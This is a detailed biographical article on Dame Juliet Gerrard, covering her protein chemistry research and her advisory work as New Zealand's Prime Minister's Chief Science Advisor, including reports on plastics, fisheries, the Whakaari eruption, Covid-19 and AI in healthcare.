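# Juliet Gerrard: biochemist and New Zealand Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, 2018–2024

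## From protein chemistry to the Prime Minister's office

Dame Juliet Gerrard (born 1967) is a British-born biochemist at the University of Auckland. She studies proteins, particularly how they join into larger structures. From 1 July 2018 to 30 June 2024 she was the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, the person who brings scientific evidence to New Zealand's head of government. She was the second holder of the post and the first woman in it, and she served three prime ministers: Jacinda Ardern, Chris Hipkins and Christopher Luxon. Her advice covered plastics, commercial fishing, a volcanic eruption, a pandemic and the use of AI in hospitals. Very little of it concerned proteins, so the way the post gave her access to other people's expertise matters as much here as her own.

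### Early life and career

Gerrard grew up in several places, including Nottingham, Grimsby, Hull and Wales, because her father changed jobs often. In a 2023 NZ Herald profile, she credited her interest in science to Mr Parrot, a chemistry teacher in Grimsby who heated lead nitrate in her first lesson and left the class to puzzle over the brown gas it gave off. She earned a first-class degree in chemistry at Oxford and completed a doctorate there in 1992, with a thesis on the enzyme dihydrodipicolinate synthase.

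After Oxford she went backpacking, decided she wanted to live in Australia or New Zealand, and took the first opportunity that came up in either country. Accounts differ on when she moved. RNZ's *Juliet Gerrard named as Chief Science Advisor* (2018) put the move "21 years ago", or 1997, and the New Zealand Science Review's *The Prime Minister's new chief science advisor* (2018) repeated the phrase. Te Pūnaha Matatini, a research centre on whose advisory board she sits, gives 1993 in its official biography, *Juliet Gerrard*, and HSTalks' *Prof. Juliet Gerrard* dates the start of her work at Crop & Food Research to the same year. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Gerrard told the NZ Herald in 2018 that both her children were born in New Zealand and were by then in their twenties, which would be barely possible if she had arrived in 1997.

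Crop & Food Research, one of New Zealand's state-owned Crown research institutes for applied science, hired her as a carbohydrate chemist. She "went straight back to protein", as she put it, and her boss forgave her once the results came in. In 1998 she became a lecturer in biochemistry at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, where she rose to full professor before she was forty. She also helped set up the Biomolecular Interaction Centre there and directed it. She recalled academia as the only place where she had met barriers as a working mother. Older men told her she had no time for the job with a toddler and a baby. In 2014 she became a professor in the schools of biological and chemical sciences at the University of Auckland, and from 2016 to 2018 she was also the science faculty's associate dean for research.

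### Three strands of protein research

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many proteins then bind to copies of themselves, and the resulting assembly often does something that a single copy does badly or not at all. Much of Gerrard's work concerns these assemblies.

A good example is dihydrodipicolinate synthase, the enzyme Gerrard studied for her doctoral thesis. Bacteria and plants use it in the first step of making the amino acid lysine, where it joins pyruvate (a common product of sugar breakdown) to a second small molecule. Humans lack this pathway and get their lysine from food. Bacteria use lysine to build proteins. As *Comparative Molecular Dynamics Simulations Provide Insight Into Antibiotic Interactions* explains, some species also use it, and others a compound made on the way to it, to link the strands of their cell walls. Without those links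 the wall gives way and the cell bursts. A drug that blocked the pathway should therefore kill bacteria without harming human cells, as Gerrard, Craig Hutton and Matthew Perugini argued in a 2007 review, *Inhibition of lysine biosynthesis*. *From Knock-Out Phenotype to Three-Dimensional Structure of a Promising Antibiotic Target* applies the same reasoning to *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a cause of pneumonia that increasingly resists standard drugs. These papers describe a drug target, and developing a medicine from it would take much more work.

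The enzyme normally works as a group of four identical copies, arranged as two tight pairs, although each pair already contains everything the reaction needs. Atkinson, Dogovski and colleagues (2012), including Gerrard, studied the common grapevine's version in *Crystal, Solution and In silico Structural Studies of Dihydrodipicolinate Synthase*. X-ray crystallography and two methods that measure proteins in solution showed that the grapevine's pairs sit back to back, whereas those of most bacteria sit head to head. Computer simulations suggested that a pair on its own flexes too much and that the second pair braces it. Earlier experiments on bacterial enzymes supported this, since mutants that formed only pairs lost much of their activity. Disrupting an assembly might therefore be another way to disable a protein, and the MacDiarmid Institute's *Emeritus Investigators* lists the design of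 drugs that do this among the possible uses of Gerrard's research.

Her work on bread was more practical. The strength of the stretchy protein network in wheat dough depends partly on crosslinks, the chemical bonds between protein chains, and bakers can add enzymes that form more of them. In 1998 Gerrard and her colleagues tested how one such enzyme, a microbial transglutaminase, affected dough and the strength of the crumb in white pan bread. Transglutaminase directly bonds lysine to another kind of amino acid. A 2005 study she worked on examined glucose oxidase, which forms crosslinks indirectly by producing an oxidising agent, and followed its effects through to loaves and croissants. Between these two studies, she published a general review of protein crosslinking in food.

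By the time of her appointment, Gerrard was treating proteins as building material. Peroxiredoxins are enzymes that form rings, and in acid the rings stack into tubes hundreds of nanometres long, which makes them attractive for building very small structures. *Self-assembly of toroidal proteins explored using native mass spectrometry* (Yewdall, Allison and colleagues, 2018), with Gerrard as the last-named author, examines whether the tubes grow in a fixed order, with whole rings forming before they stack, or by several interchangeable routes.

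The team used native mass spectrometry, which weighs protein assemblies without breaking them apart. The weight shows how many copies of the protein an assembly contains. In mildly alkaline solution (pH 8), the human protein they studied appeared only as rings of twelve. When they moved it into acid (pH 4), stacks of up to seven rings appeared at once, most often three. There were no partial rings of four, six or eight copies, which should have appeared if the tubes grew piece by piece, so the tubes grow by adding whole rings. Returning the solution to pH 8 took them apart in under a minute. Adding a tail of 27 amino acids to each protein limited the stacks to two or three rings, which gives a designer some control over length.

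In a second experiment, the researchers collided rings with an inert gas. The rings broke into halves, or into pieces of four and eight, before the pairs inside them separated. Neighbouring pairs are joined more weakly because the contact between them has about a third of the area of the contact within a pair. The rings, unlike the tubes, may therefore form by more than one route. Breaking rings in a gas is indirect evidence of how they form in water, and the researchers state this conclusion more cautiously in the paper.

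### Committees, company and honours

The job of Chief Science Advisor required judging work outside her own field, which Gerrard had practised at the Marsden Fund. The fund pays for curiosity-driven research in all disciplines, and she had won grants from it in 1998 and 2003. In the Science Media Centre's *PM's new Chief Science Advisor*, Andrew Cleland, then chief executive of the Royal Society Te Apārangi (New Zealand's national academy), said she sat on the fund's council for ten years and chaired it for the last six, finishing at the end of 2017. The Governor-General of New Zealand's *Professor Dame Juliet Gerrard, DNZM, of Auckland, for services to science* lists her as chair from 2012 to 2018.

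She also had commercial experience. From 2012 to 2016 she held an Industry and Outreach Fellowship from Callaghan Innovation, a government agency that supported business research. From 2013 to 2018 she was a director of Plant & Food Research, the institute that had absorbed her first New Zealand employer. In 2015 she founded a company, Hi-Aspect, to make protein nanofibres from raw materials that included milk proteins and fish eye lenses, a waste product. The company tested the strong fibre, which was similar to spider silk, for skin care and medical use. She found bridging the gap with investors "a real challenge", and left the company in 2018 to become Chief Science Advisor.

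Gerrard received a national award for sustained excellence in teaching in 2004. The Royal Society of New Zealand elected her a fellow in 2012, and the Royal Society of Chemistry in Britain made her an honorary fellow in 2018. In the 2021 New Year Honours she became a Dame Companion of the New Zealand Order of Merit, for services to science. According to the Governor-General's biography, she has more than 175 publications, including three books.

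### The 2018 appointment

New Zealand had no chief science advisor until 2009, when Prime Minister John Key, who had campaigned on creating the role, appointed Sir Peter Gluckman, a medical researcher at the University of Auckland. Gluckman held the post for nine years. In his last months, he released a report that found no documented case of anyone falling ill from living with methamphetamine residue left by other people's smoking. The state housing agency had been evicting tenants over such residue, and the government directed it to compensate about 800 of them. The post therefore had an unusually high profile when Gluckman left.

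Gerrard did not apply for the role. Morton reports in *Exit interview* (2024) that she nearly ignored a call from a withheld number, which was the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) inviting her to an interview. Officials had rung around for names, and nobody had told her that hers was among them. She called back the next morning to say she was interested, and later had a second interview, alone with Ardern. In the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *Sir Peter Gluckman congratulates Professor Juliet Gerrard on her appointment* (2018), Gluckman described "an extensive search" among academics and scientists at Crown research institutes. The two accounts are compatible, but a search by telephone favours people already known to those on the calls. Gluckman later called his own appointment "very informal" and hers "semi-formal", and he expected the process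 to become more robust.

Ardern announced Gerrard's appointment at the university on 12 June 2018, six days before the peroxiredoxin paper came out. Shaun Hendy, a physicist at Auckland who disclosed that he was Gerrard's colleague and friend, called her "a brilliant choice" because she had worked in both universities and Crown research institutes. He said she would now need to widen her contacts across government.

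### What the post consisted of

In law the Chief Science Advisor was a committee of one. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *The New Zealand Science Advisory System*, a briefing note from Gluckman's time, explains that the post took the form of an advisory board with a single member who reported directly to the Prime Minister. The arrangement let a working academic fill the role on secondment, without joining the public service. Cabinet made the appointment, for a renewable term of three years, and Ardern's government renewed Gerrard's in 2021. In papers it released under the title *Official Information Act request* (2024), DPMC listed the functions of the post:

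- to promote understanding of science among the public, officials and politicians
- to improve the use of evidence in making and evaluating policy
- to represent New Zealand's interests abroad through science, when the Prime Minister asked
- to promote science and technology education
- to comment on scientific issues, subject to the "no surprises" principle
- to research topics on which the Prime Minister had requested advice
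- to focus on issues facing Māori and Pacific communities where science could help most
- to take on other tasks by agreement with the Prime Minister

This list omits a role that Gluckman's briefing note had included, acting as a sounding board on science policy itself. Gerrard's Office (the staff of about seven in 2023 who supported her from the university) stated in *Our role* that she did not try to influence funding or operations within the science system. She largely kept to this, so she did not have to argue for her own profession's budget, but she also said little in public about the question many scientists cared about most.

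"No surprises" is a convention across New Zealand's government. Under it, the Chief Science Advisor Forum's *Terms of Reference* (2021) required science advisors to consider how their advice and public statements might affect wider government policy, and to warn the relevant people in advance about anything likely to need a public response. These terms gave ministers advance notice but no veto. Gerrard's Office sent its public summaries to the Prime Minister and relevant ministers before putting them on its website. Full reports would generally become public too. But some requests from ministers were confidential, so outsiders cannot check what she told them in response.

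Gerrard convened the Forum, a regular meeting of science advisors from across government. Gluckman had built up the network, which she called his "great legacy", but it had weaknesses. Just before Gerrard started, Lisa Owen interviewed her for Newshub Nation's *Juliet Gerrard* and cited Gluckman's 2017 complaint that some departments had claimed their science advisor's support without asking for it. Gerrard wanted the advisors to work as a group. She told The Spinoff, in *'I literally covered my wall in Post-it notes'* (2018), that departments had appointed them one by one and nobody had looked at the whole group, which had "lots of old white guys, not many women, and no Māori voice", and no economist.

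By June 2024 the Forum had 17 members besides Gerrard, including an economic advisor from the Treasury and advisors from the drinking-water regulator and the emergency management agency. Gerrard did not manage them, since each normally answered to the head of a ministry or agency. "They work for the public service, and I work for a politician," she said in 2023. The Forum met about ten times a year. Members exchanged information and reviewed one another's work when asked, but they did not have to agree. They kept the discussions confidential, though the Forum recorded a summary.

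For her working standards she borrowed four words from a comment in the journal *Nature*. Donnelly and colleagues (2018), in *Four principles for synthesizing evidence*, argued that analyses for policymakers should be inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible. They were writing about evidence synthesis, which means gathering and weighing existing research on a question instead of doing new experiments. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Principles for good evidence synthesis for policy* gives the words some content:

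| Principle | What it asks of a synthesis |
|---|---|
| Rigour | Use the fullest body of evidence that is feasible, reduce bias, get independent review |
| Inclusivity | Involve policymakers, many kinds of evidence and people with a range of skills |
| Transparency | Admit assumptions, gaps and disputes, and declare interests |
| Accessibility | Write plainly, deliver in time, publish free online |

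Gerrard broadened the second of these, inclusivity, to also include who became a scientist or an advisor, and whether kaupapa Māori research (research designed and led on Māori terms) counted as evidence. She thought such research did count, and that the existing evidence base had made too little use of it. Accessibility meant a short public summary alongside each dense report.

### Independence on a government budget

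According to the University of Auckland's *Celebrating science in Aotearoa*, Gerrard remained a university employee, seconded to the government four days a week, and worked from Auckland instead of the capital, Wellington, to protect her independence. She spent the fifth day supervising postgraduate students. She gave up her board roles and could not apply for research funding in New Zealand during her term.

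The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives a budget of NZ$1.295 million for the year to June 2024, of which DPMC paid $795,000 and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which oversees science policy, paid $500,000. Staff accounted for $1.03 million and research for $120,000, and the rest went to travel and running costs. Gerrard also received a $25,000 honorarium, paid to her directly. These figures are estimates and exclude the university's in-kind contributions, such as meeting rooms and financial administration.

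In 2018, Owen asked Gerrard how independent she could be when the job description made the advisor "terminable at the will of the Prime Minister". Gerrard conceded that the way the post was set up needed a hard look. She said her university job meant she could still pay her mortgage if a prime minister dismissed her, and that otherwise she relied on the integrity of the people in such roles. She also thought it helped that her terms were out of step with elections, so an advisor would normally serve more than one government.

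The mortgage argument is right that an advisor with a professorship to return to can risk giving unwelcome advice. But Gerrard's chair at Auckland did not protect the post itself. A government that tired of the advice could stop funding the Office or leave the job empty. For this reason, Hendy had argued for a parliamentary commission for science, which would not depend on the government of the day. The opposite view is that a university base matters less than it seems. Gerrard's successor, John Roche, remained a public servant and told 1News, in *PM's new chief science advisor on role changes* (2025), that this made no difference to how frank his advice was, though he could hardly have said otherwise.

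The Prime Minister's most routine influence was over the choice of subjects. Gerrard could propose a major report, but she needed the Prime Minister's agreement to begin one, and the two of them settled a work programme together. This gave her much less freedom in choosing questions than in answering them. She defended the arrangement on practical grounds, seeing "no point in advising into a policy wilderness". So in her first hundred days, while Ardern was on parental leave, she toured the country's research institutions asking where good evidence was going unused, and covered her office wall with the replies on Post-it notes. She and Ardern then looked for topics where the notes matched decisions the government was about to make, and plastics came out near the top.

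## Advising Ardern: plastics, fishing, a volcanic eruption and Covid-19

### Plastics

Ardern made plastics the subject of Gerrard's first major report. Early in 2019 the Office convened an expert panel to guide the report and shape its recommendations. Its members came from universities, the Sustainable Business Council and the Māori Biosecurity Network, according to Research Professional News' *Chief scientist tells universities to carve out a niche in biodegradable plastics*. While the panel worked, Gerrard's staff passed evidence to officials at the Ministry for the Environment as it accumulated.

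The panel's report, *Rethinking Plastics in Aotearoa New Zealand*, came out on 8 December 2019 with 51 recommendations. The main one was a national plastics action plan, which the panel wanted to prioritise cutting plastic waste at source over better recycling. So many recommendations are hard to reconcile with Morton's description of the advisor's job as informing policy but never prescribing it, but Ardern had encouraged the panel to be specific. At the launch she named polystyrene meat trays, cups and takeaway containers as the next items to phase out. Eugenie Sage, the associate environment minister, said she aimed to confirm a full response within six months, according to Scoop's *Govt pledges next steps on plastic waste*.

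The government took eight months to respond. In its 2024 annual report, the Office wrote that the government had agreed with, or agreed to investigate, all 51 recommendations. The summary of the Ministry for the Environment's *Rethinking Plastics in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) claims this only for "the majority". The ministry's item-by-item replies support the Office's account, since none is a refusal, but some of the agreement meant little. The ministry plainly agreed with 13 recommendations and agreed only with "the intent" of another 33. For the remaining five, on data, it accepted that New Zealand's records on plastics needed improving. In many cases the next step was "scoping work". When the panel asked for a special innovation fund, the ministry pointed to existing research grants and set no deadline. One of the recommendations it plainly agreed with was a deposit scheme for drink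 containers, but ministers had still to decide whether to have one.

Some of what the panel wanted was also already happening. Cabinet had approved a wider levy on landfill waste in June 2020, and in July the government had named six types of product, including plastic packaging, whose producers would have to join schemes for managing the waste. The ministry did list several new commitments as responses to the report, including the action plan, guidelines for government purchasing and work on the gaps in data. These are the best evidence of Gerrard's influence because the ministry, not her Office, linked them to the report.

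The response came with a proposal to phase out seven single-use items and some plastics that are hard to recycle. In a statement on Scoop, Greenpeace objected that throwaway drink bottles, of which New Zealanders bought about a billion a year, should be phased out too. Later in 2020 the Governor-General included the panel's recommendations in the Speech from the Throne, which sets out a new government's programme. The ministry later published the *National Plastics Action Plan*, and the government set up a Plastics Innovation Fund after all.

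### Commercial fishing

Ardern also requested the second major report, asking how data and science could improve fisheries management and whether current fishing was sustainable. The Office worked within the existing law, the Fisheries Act 1996. According to its *Annual report 2021* (2021), staff consulted more than 100 people and organisations in research, industry, government and environmental groups. Gerrard and the project's leader, Celia Cunningham, flew to the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of the mainland, to see how crews there caught rock lobster and pāua, a large edible sea snail. Craig Ellison, who co-chaired the expert panel, introduced the team to the industry.

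The resulting report, published on 22 March 2021, was more than 400 pages long. Much of it concerned how to make decisions when the evidence is limited and disputed. The sea is hard to survey, and different groups held data that nobody had properly combined. The Office observed that many people used the lack of data as an excuse not to act. It wanted those involved to be as open about what they did not know as about what they knew. The panel called for more holistic management that also took account of recreational fishing, climate change and sediment washing off the land. The Office admitted that some of the ideas were old and that some of the new ones would fail.

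The Office thought plastics had been easier than fishing because the project had "social license", meaning the public broadly accepted that the government should act. All the main players were willing to change, and officials wanted evidence because they were about to make policy. In fishing, the Office found "a murky world of conflicting positions", so staff gave a large part of the report to the industry's circumstances and spent many hours on wording that would satisfy the peer reviewers. The reception of the plastics report supports this explanation, since even Plastics NZ, the manufacturers' association, welcomed it, according to the Office's page of media coverage. But the environment ministry could also agree with the report more easily because it endorsed several things the ministry was already doing.

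The panel's recommendation for a single minister for oceans and fisheries took effect before publication, when Ardern created that portfolio after the 2020 election. The Office counts this as a success. It had been discussing the recommendations with officials in advance, so the panel may well have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove it. In 2021 the Office had itself described leadership on the oceans as "beyond the bounds of science advice".

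David Parker, who held the new portfolio, announced the government's formal response in August 2022, 17 months after the report was published. According to the Office, the government accepted most of the recommendations at least in part and had carried out some by 2024. Parker said the report had already shaped the government's approach. This is a stronger endorsement than the Office's own, but a minister announcing a late response had reason to give it. The government's plan for transforming the fishing industry also drew on the report for its actions on innovation, data and new products, which were probably the parts the industry had least reason to resist.

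### Whakaari/White Island

The day after the plastics launch, Gerrard was at Government House to see a documentary about the project. At 2.11 that afternoon Whakaari, a volcanic island 48 km off the Bay of Plenty coast, erupted with 47 people on it, most of them cruise ship passengers.

The eruption killed 22 people, although sources give different totals. Hosie, Pettigrew and Bibby (2020), in *Whakaari/White Island Volcanic Eruption Response*, an official review, counted 21 dead, including two people whose bodies were never found. In June 2020 the Bay of Plenty CDEM Group (2020), the regional civil defence body, gave the same total and noted that two survivors were still in hospital in Germany. The Office's later figures are 22 dead and 25 injured, which add up to the 47 people on the island. Morton's death toll of 24 must be wrong, because with the 25 injured he reports it adds up to 49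 people.

Gerrard joined the first crisis meetings and spent what she called, in the foreword to the Office's 2020 annual report, "an intense week in and around the bunker", the national crisis centre at Parliament. Volcanologists at GNS Science, the state institute for earth sciences, knew the island well, and Gerrard put their knowledge into a form that the people running the response could use within hours. She was not a volcanologist, so she kept an expert beside her to correct her whenever she simplified something so much that it became false.

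Police wanted to recover the bodies still on the island. Scientists advised them on conditions there, what a recovery team would need and how to care for and transport the bodies, according to RNZ's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019). GNS Science estimated the chance of another eruption within 24 hours. The NZ Herald reported that this was 35–50 per cent on Tuesday 10 December and 40–60 per cent on Wednesday, when the head of civil defence said a recovery could not go ahead. By Thursday it was 50–60 per cent, according to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019). GNS Science also mapped how the risk of death fell with distance from the crater.

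The same figures show why the response needed someone to explain the science to non-scientists. On that Thursday, with the forecast at its worst, GNS Science lowered the official alert level from 3 to 2. A layperson would mistake this for good news. The alert level describes what a volcano is doing at the time, and it had been at 2 when Whakaari erupted.

A team from the SAS, the army's special forces, landed shortly after eight on the Friday morning and brought back six bodies. Morton puts the chance of a further death during the three-hour mission at about 6 per cent, without naming who calculated it. The chance of an eruption was higher. If the risk was even through the day, Thursday's estimate of 50–60 per cent over 24 hours comes to roughly 8–11 per cent over three hours. An eruption would not necessarily have killed anyone on the team, so 6 per cent is plausible. Gerrard, who found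 the wait "nerve-wracking", said the scientists had not made the decision to go but had supplied information that made it possible.

Hosie and colleagues gathered observations from 25 agencies for their review. Several praised the Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee, a formal body that worked directly with the operational teams in Whakatāne, the nearest town. But people inside and outside the committee were unsure of its purpose, and it had no standard procedures. The praise for the committee does not measure what Gerrard added in Wellington.

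The National Emergency Management Agency was eight days old when the volcano erupted, and it had no chief science advisor. Gerrard's Office lobbied for one, and Tom Wilson became the first in 2022. The Office says its lobbying led to the appointment, though the confusion described in the official review was also a reason to make it.

### Covid-19

A few months before the pandemic, Gerrard asked a group working under Sir Patrick Vallance, her British counterpart, which crisis they most feared having to advise on. They said a respiratory virus.

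When Covid-19 arrived, many decision-makers did not know the basic concepts of infectious disease. In the first weeks, Gerrard's team wrote summaries almost every day of what scientists knew, what they did not know and how confident they were, and sent them to anyone who wanted them. Ian Town, the chief science advisor at the Ministry of Health, steadily received information from health officials around the world. Gerrard drew on other governments' science advisors, many of whom she had met on a trip to Britain, Canada and the United States in 2019. The Office also put experts in touch with decision-makers and helped to build a database of relevant research projects, which Gerrard later thought should have existed before the pandemic.

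Much of this advice is public. The Office's *Publications* page has bundles of Gerrard's advice to Ardern from March 2020 to September 2021, and short papers on questions such as whether the virus was airborne (May 2020) and whether masks worked (August 2020). The paper on vaccines went through three versions in under four months. Gerrard also answered questions from the public in a video with Ardern and the science communicator Michelle Dickinson. The video drew more than 1.8 million views.

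Advice on genome sequencing led to a change in practice. A virus's genetic code changes slightly as it spreads, so comparing virus samples from two patients helps to show whether their infections are linked. New Zealand had so few cases that it could sequence almost all of them. In September 2020 Michael Bunce, chief scientist at the Environmental Protection Authority and a member of the Forum, wrote a rapid review of how to make better use of sequencing. The Ministry of Health then took him on secondment to help build it into the Ministry's systems. According to the Office, the results supplied missing links in several contact-tracing investigations.

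By then Gerrard's role was shrinking. A dedicated directorate at the Ministry of Health had replaced the improvised groups of the first wave, and the Office wrote in 2021 that Town had "done the heavy lifting" on Covid-19 science advice. Ardern still sought Gerrard's help, and in October 2021 asked her and Town to gather experts to comment on a draft of the "traffic light" system, the restrictions that would apply once enough people were vaccinated. The Office judged the final version "significantly strengthened". It published the experts' feedback, but this does not show which changes ministers would have made anyway.

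The Office's largest claim is that its briefings supported decisions "that saved lives". There is good evidence that the decisions did save lives. Gerrard pointed to one of the lowest excess death tolls in the world, and Morton cites modelling which found that locking down three weeks later could have ended the country's chance of eliminating the virus. It is much harder to establish how much Gerrard's advice contributed, because Ardern's government had several other sources of information. The Ministry of Health (2020) produced its own situation reports from 21 January 2020, daily for most of that year. Te Pūnaha Matatini, the research centre that Shaun Hendy directed, won the 2020 Prime Minister's Science Prize for modelling how the virus might spread (AgScience, *2020 Prime Minister's Science Prizes are awarded*).

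RNZ's *Dr Juliet Gerrard on six years as PM Science Advisor* (2024) calls Gerrard "integral" to the country's cautious response, and Ardern thanked her in her farewell speech to Parliament. This is good evidence that Ardern listened to her, but no one can separate the effect of her advice from that of Town, the modellers and the health officials. Her clearest contribution was in the first months, when the official channels were still forming and she could quickly find the right expert.

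### Public explainers and a second term

The Office also wrote explainers for the public. Ardern requested one on 5G mobile networks, which came out in November 2019. False stories about radiation and mind control were already circulating, and an Auckland woman had built a $30,000 wall to shield her home from a cell tower. The explainer covered questions such as whether 5G could disrupt bees or be used as a weapon.

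Ardern also requested a report on cannabis before the 2020 referendum on legalising recreational use. An expert panel that Gerrard led with Tracey McIntosh, the chief science advisor at the Ministry of Social Development, set out what might follow from a yes or a no vote. It found that legalisation could reduce harm but that much was uncertain. People viewed the website more than 84,000 times before voters narrowly rejected legalisation, by 50.7 to 48.4 per cent.

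An explainer on fluoride in drinking water appeared in June 2021. It examined research published since a 2014 review by the Royal Society Te Apārangi and, like that review, concluded that fluoride at the levels used in New Zealand had no significant adverse effects. It also found that fluoride reduced tooth decay, which mattered most for narrowing the health gap between rich and poor. One opponent responded with a press release headed "Chief Science Advisor releases pure propaganda". The Office's 2024 annual report stated that the media had "widely referenced" the explainer, but the source it cited was this press release. The Office also says that the explainer formed part of the evidence for changes to the law on fluoridation.

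Gerrard said she first experienced an "anti-science backlash" over the work on 5G. A worried friend sent her a meme that showed her photograph with a caption along the lines of "New Zealand's most hated woman". The hostility grew during the pandemic, and she changed her social media settings to keep abusive replies from swamping her accounts. She avoided looking at most of the abuse, but saw enough to think that some of it was aimed at her as a woman. She said Siouxsie Wiles, a microbiologist who was far more prominent in the media, had suffered much worse. Gerrard stayed on social media and described her experience there as positive overall.

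Ardern reappointed Gerrard in June 2021. In the announcement, which Edlin reprinted in *Professor Dame Juliet Gerrard is reappointed as Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor*, Ardern singled out her work on Covid-19 and the Whakaari eruption, and called her work on plastics and sustainable fishing "invaluable". The government did not formally respond to the fishing report until 14 months later. In her second term, Gerrard planned to focus more on women in science and early-career researchers.

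## The 2023 report on AI in healthcare

Chris Hipkins succeeded Ardern in January 2023 and later that year asked Gerrard for a report on AI. ChatGPT had made AI a topic of public discussion, and the national health system had about 8,000 vacancies. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor planned a series of projects on AI in different fields and started with healthcare. The resulting report, *Capturing the benefits of AI in healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023), was the only full report on AI that the Office completed before Gerrard left.

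### Authors and scope

Gerrard co-chaired the nine-member expert panel with Ian Town of the Ministry of Health, her colleague from the Covid-19 response. Two members, James Maclaurin and Karaitiana Taiuru, drew up the report's principles. Another, Robyn Whittaker, already chaired the group that vets AI proposals for Health New Zealand, the agency that runs the public hospitals. A reference group of more than 100 people, including academics, officials and entrepreneurs, also contributed.

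The Office delivered draft recommendations before the October election, which Hipkins lost, and published the full report on 15 December, when Luxon was Prime Minister. The terms of reference had called for "a short report", but it ran to 153 pages. The Office also offered a two-page summary and a 43-page version online.

Under the terms of reference, the Office was to survey New Zealand's expertise in AI, examine the opportunities and challenges of AI in healthcare, and make recommendations to the government. It promised to focus on opportunities. The terms excluded AI's effects on the wider economy, existential threats, and the relationship between AI and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge).

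The report also left out artificial general intelligence, although it cited forecasts of its arrival ranging from two years to two decades. The recommendations covered only five years, so the omission was reasonable if the later forecasts were right, but under the earliest forecasts the technology would arrive while the recommendations still applied. The report stated that this did not change its advice, but did not explain why.

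### A clinic in 2035

The report opens with a story about Jade, a GP in Auckland in 2035. Her grandfather, also a GP, retired burnt out in the early 2020s, but Jade has time for lunch. Before her patient Hēmi arrives, software has detected problems with his heart rate and blood pressure and suggested that he come in. It also gives Jade several treatment options, which she and Hēmi discuss before she adjusts his medication. His wife, Ngahuia, does not want to share data from a wearable device, and the clinic treats her anyway. During a video call with Karen, a dialysis patient on Great Barrier Island, software analyses her cough and estimates an 85 per cent chance that she has Covid-19. Jade passes this on to the local GP, who will bring a test.

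In the story, software does the measuring, scheduling and note-taking, which leaves the doctor more time to talk to patients. The forecast is optimistic, because the software never makes a serious mistake and the national rollout in the late 2020s went smoothly. But Karen still sees her local GP only when she can afford to.

### The recommendations

The report follows the story with 17 principles and then 22 recommendations grouped into eight themes. It does not rank the themes, but it divides most of the recommendations into work for the first two years and work for the following three.

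| Theme | Recommendations | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the landscape | 1–5 | Find out what clinics need, how current law affects AI, and who has the relevant skills |
| The human element of care | 6–7 | Ask staff and the public what they are comfortable with; identify tasks that need a person |
| Enabling adoption | 8–9 | Set rules for evaluation and liability; review funding |
| Confidence and trust | 10–12 | Tell the public about benefits, limits and errors; train staff |
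| Tackling inequity | 13 | Assess every tool for bias before the public system uses it |
| Te ao Māori (the Māori world) | 14–16 | Share decisions with Māori; settle how Māori data sovereignty applies; train more Māori specialists |
| Data and systems | 17–18 | Improve health data; publish clear rules for access |
| Future opportunities | 19–22 | Fund research, including a national centre; help companies bring products to market |

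Eight of the 22 recommendations begin by asking officials to "understand" something or develop an understanding of it. This makes the report much more tentative than the one on plastics. Caution made sense for a rapid report on a fast-changing technology, but it also made the advice easy to accept without doing much, and made it hard to check afterwards whether officials had followed it.

The report's firmer recommendations included making automation the default once an evaluation had shown that a tool clearly saved time or money, unless there was a compelling reason against it. The report also recommended that regulators limit the use of any type of tool that nobody had yet established a good way to evaluate.

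### A case study: breast density

One of the report's 14 case studies is about Volpara Health, a Wellington company whose software measures breast density from mammograms. Density is the proportion of breast tissue that is fibrous and glandular rather than fatty. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see on an X-ray. Doctors had discussed the importance of density since the 1970s, but judging it by eye was so subjective that, according to Volpara's founder, Ralph Highnam, the field fell into disrepute.

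The software combines X-ray physics with deep learning, a method in which many-layered networks learn patterns from examples. In the sample result, 24.4 per cent of a woman's breast tissue is dense. A separate risk model uses this figure and others, such as her body mass index, to estimate her lifetime risk of breast cancer at 23 per cent. That might qualify her for genetic testing or an extra scan by MRI.

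The main evidence in the case study is that clinics used the software in more than 40 per cent of breast screenings in the United States, or over 15 million women a year. This suggests that clinics find it useful, but the case study does not compare cancers found or lives saved with and without it. The report has better evidence elsewhere for the general approach. In Denmark, researchers used data on the country's women to predict who was most at risk. Screening by predicted risk found more invasive cancers than screening by age alone, for the same number of screens. In another trial, AI replaced one of the two people who normally read each mammogram. The interim results were promising, but the writers thought it too early to draw conclusions.

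Other parts of the report discuss risks that the case study does not cover. A radiologist may come to trust the software too much and stop looking carefully (automation bias). The software may work less well for women who are poorly represented in its training data. If it finds more cancers, hospitals may not have the staff to treat them. The report proposes that a clinician competent to make the same judgement check any result that affects treatment, that health agencies audit tools for bias, and that evaluators ask whether hospitals can cope with the extra patients. New Zealand is well placed to test such software on its own population because its national screening programme has kept a record of every mammogram since it began.

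Highnam is the only person quoted in the case study. He also belonged to the reference group, and his company supplied the cover image. Michael Witbrock, a member of the expert panel, disclosed a small shareholding in Volpara. An independent radiologist's view would have helped, although these connections do not make the description wrong.

### Supervision, liability and regulation

Much of the advice depends on the distinction between predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis, and evaluators can count how often it is right. Generative AI produces open-ended text or images, and in 2023 there was no established way to evaluate it for medical work. At the time, Health New Zealand did not allow staff to use generative AI for diagnostic information or to handle patient information. The Office asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading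 model, about a swollen ankle. It gave sensible general advice and recommended seeing a doctor, though a single good answer does not show that the model is safe.

For predictive AI, the principles relied on representative training data, transparency and human oversight. For generative AI, whose workings are harder to explain, they relied more on regular audits with published results. They allowed AI to do low-risk tasks without supervision if audits showed a benefit, such as better accuracy or lower cost without a loss of quality. For medium-risk tasks, an audit had to show that the AI was more accurate or less biased than the people it replaced. The principles always compared AI with the care a patient would realistically receive, because a flawed tool may still be better than a long wait.

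According to the principles, as AI becomes more powerful, people "will be less competent at supervising it". Audits can partly address this because an auditor can check results without following the reasoning behind them, but only if someone eventually learns the right answer.

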